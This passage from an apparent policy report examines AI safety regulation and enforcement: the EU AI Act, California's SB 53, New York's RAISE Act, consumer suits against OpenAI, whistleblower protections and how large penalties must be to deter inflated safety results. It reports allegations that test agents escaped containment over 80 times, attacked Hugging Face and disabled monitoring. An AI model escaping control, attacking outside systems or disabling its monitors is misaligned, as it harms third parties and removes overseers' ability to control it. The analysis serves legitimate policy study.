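The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, test it and fine the developer. It can also fine a company for intentionally or negligently giving it misleading information.

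New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but does not take effect until January 2027.

| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
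| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | European Commission | Attorney general |

A developer with yearly revenue of $30 billion could face a European fine of $900 million.

### Consumer protection law

Older consumer laws can cover safety claims that SB 53 leaves out. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent. It sued Volkswagen in 2016 over the company's "clean diesel" advertising. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.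 Opening an inquiry does not amount to accusing a company of wrongdoing. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can get an order against the company and seek fines if the company breaks it.

States have similar laws. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of endangering children, misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. OpenAI responded that it had built in protections such as parental controls and would keep working with experts to strengthen them.

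These suits mostly concern the chatbot's conversations with customers, and a product can be unsafe without anyone having inflated a test. An earlier suit by Florida comes closer to alleging organizational cheating. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state's attorney general accuses the company of concealing serious risks and "suppressing internal safety warnings". No court has decided whether any of these allegations is true.

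### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts OpenAI's public assurances with what the state says the company did. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

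| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face |
| Its test environments could contain the models | It kept testing despite evidence that they could not |

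The state also objects that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing. Removing safeguards is normal in tests of dangerous abilities, so this part of the case depends on whether OpenAI contained and monitored the models well enough. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, also reports an allegation that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring its own *Preparedness Framework* called for.

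According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only about a third of these incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the number disclosed as 27, while Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives it as 28.

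This gap does not prove that OpenAI hid serious incidents. *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (Radar Digital, 2026) points out that a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack on someone else's system. Many of the undisclosed cases may have been minor, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. Outsiders can't tell, and Bonta says his office can't either. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports his complaint that the company had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of incidents.

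SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of them. The law generally requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. They may also have to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An earlier version of the bill defined reportable incidents more broadly, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

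OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack. He is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. But OpenAI could still have misled the public about how well it was handling the problem, and whether it did is for the court to decide.

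### Whether the penalties are large enough

SB 53's fines are too small to affect the choice between accepting a delay and inflating a metric. To cancel the $295 million gain in the delay example, the state would have to prove 295 violations at the maximum penalty, or 2,950 if the chance of detection were 10%.

California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants in its suit against OpenAI. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $400,000, which the company in the delay example loses in less than an hour.

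Courts can count violations in other ways, however. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for deceptive marketing of medical implants. It allowed a count of roughly 240,000 violations, at $1,250 each, based on how many deceptive communications the company had circulated. If a court similarly counted each customer who received a false safety claim as a violation, the penalty for 1.2 million customers at $2,500 each would be $3 billion. That would deter the company in the example even with a 10% chance of detection.

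A European fine of $900 million would deter cheating if the chance of detection were above 33%. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a consumer-protection approach like the eight states' won $942 million from Meta. A penalty of that size would deter cheating if the chance of detection were above about 31%.

A lawsuit can also cost a company more than the fine. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates. If a judge stopped the company in the example from releasing its model for 30 days, the company would lose the $300 million it had cheated to save. Lawyers can demand internal messages and question executives under oath, which may expose other inflated results. Customers who ignored an advocacy group's complaint might take the company's own emails more seriously. Once a developer sells shares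 to the public, investors can sue over false safety claims that affected the share price.

These costs are hard to predict, and some fall on companies that did nothing wrong. A company can spend years defending itself against a weak case.

### Why insiders matter

Outsiders can't test a model that its developer uses only internally or see which tests the developer abandoned, but the developer's employees may know about both. The earlier calculation used a 2% chance that each person who knows about a faked result would expose it. The table shows what happens if better legal protection raises that chance to 5%, assuming each person decides independently.

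| Chance that each person exposes the fake | People who know | Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 18% | $1.6 billion |
| 2% | 30 | 45% | $650 million |
| 5% | 10 | 40% | $740 million |
| 5% | 30 | 79% | $380 million |

With ten people in the know, the European fine of $900 million would not deter the company at 2%, but it would at 5%.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from them and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. The agreements would have made an inflated safety test result harder to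 expose, though nobody has shown that they concealed one.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly fills this gap by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework or make misleading statements about it.

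SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The company can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

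Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, send monthly updates to those who do, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. An executive accused in a report does not receive it. The quarterly reports would make it harder for leaders to keep the kind of deniability that Atlanta's superintendent had.

SB 53's special protections leave out many people who might know about an inflated result. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although contractors often write test questions or grade answers. The undisclosed funding behind Epoch AI's FrontierMath drew wide attention after a contractor complained on a public forum, but the special protections cover neither contractors nor public posts. An engineer or accountant whose job does not involve the risks SB 53 covers has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which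 protects reports of suspected illegal conduct but not reports of dangers that break no law.

European law is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act. They protect contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. But many of the leading developers' staff work in the United States. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect contractors there too. It would also cover reports of serious dangers from AI even if no law had been broken.

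After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states sent OpenAI a letter that raised the treatment of people who report unlawful or harmful activity at the company (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The states also asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show that it was able to run them responsibly.

Legal protection can't remove all the risk of speaking up. An employee who wins a case may still spend years in court and struggle to find another job in a small industry. SB 53 offers no reward to offset these risks, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases.

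### Penalties and candour

Heavy penalties may also make developers less willing to look for problems or admit them. Some of California's evidence against OpenAI came from the company itself, which told prosecutors about the 80 incidents. Newsday reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. Lawyers might well respond by advising developers to monitor less, run fewer tests and put less in writing.

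A law that fined developers $10 million for each incident they found would give them a financial reason to monitor badly. If two companies each had 80 incidents, a careful one that found them all would pay $800 million, while a careless one that found only ten would pay $100 million.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by punishing false statements instead of bad results. SB 53 mostly takes this approach. Under it, a developer can legally report 30 harmful answers and delay its model, but it can't change the count to 18. A company could still avoid the test altogether, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks but lets them choose the tests. A stronger law could require a minimum amount of testing, so that a company could not escape liability by not testing.

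Confidential reporting also makes honesty less risky for companies. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymous totals. Companies may therefore report more to the state, but customers will not learn which developer had the most incidents.

Regulators in other fields reduce penalties for companies that report themselves promptly. Under the EPA's audit policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through regular checks, reports it within 21 days, corrects it and meets several other conditions. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. SB 53 has no specific discount for self-reporting, but its penalties depend on the violation's severity.

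For deliberate cheating, the discount has to make confessing cheaper than staying silent without making it profitable to cheat and confess later. Suppose the company in the delay example faced a penalty of $5 billion and a 10% chance of detection. Staying silent would cost it $500 million on average. A $400 million penalty for a prompt confession would make confessing the better choice, but would still exceed the $295 million the company had gained by cheating. A company that had made an honest mistake could pay nothing. Under SB 53's cap, a company that faked one result and stayed silent would face an average penalty of only $100,000, so even a complete pardon would give it little reason to confess.
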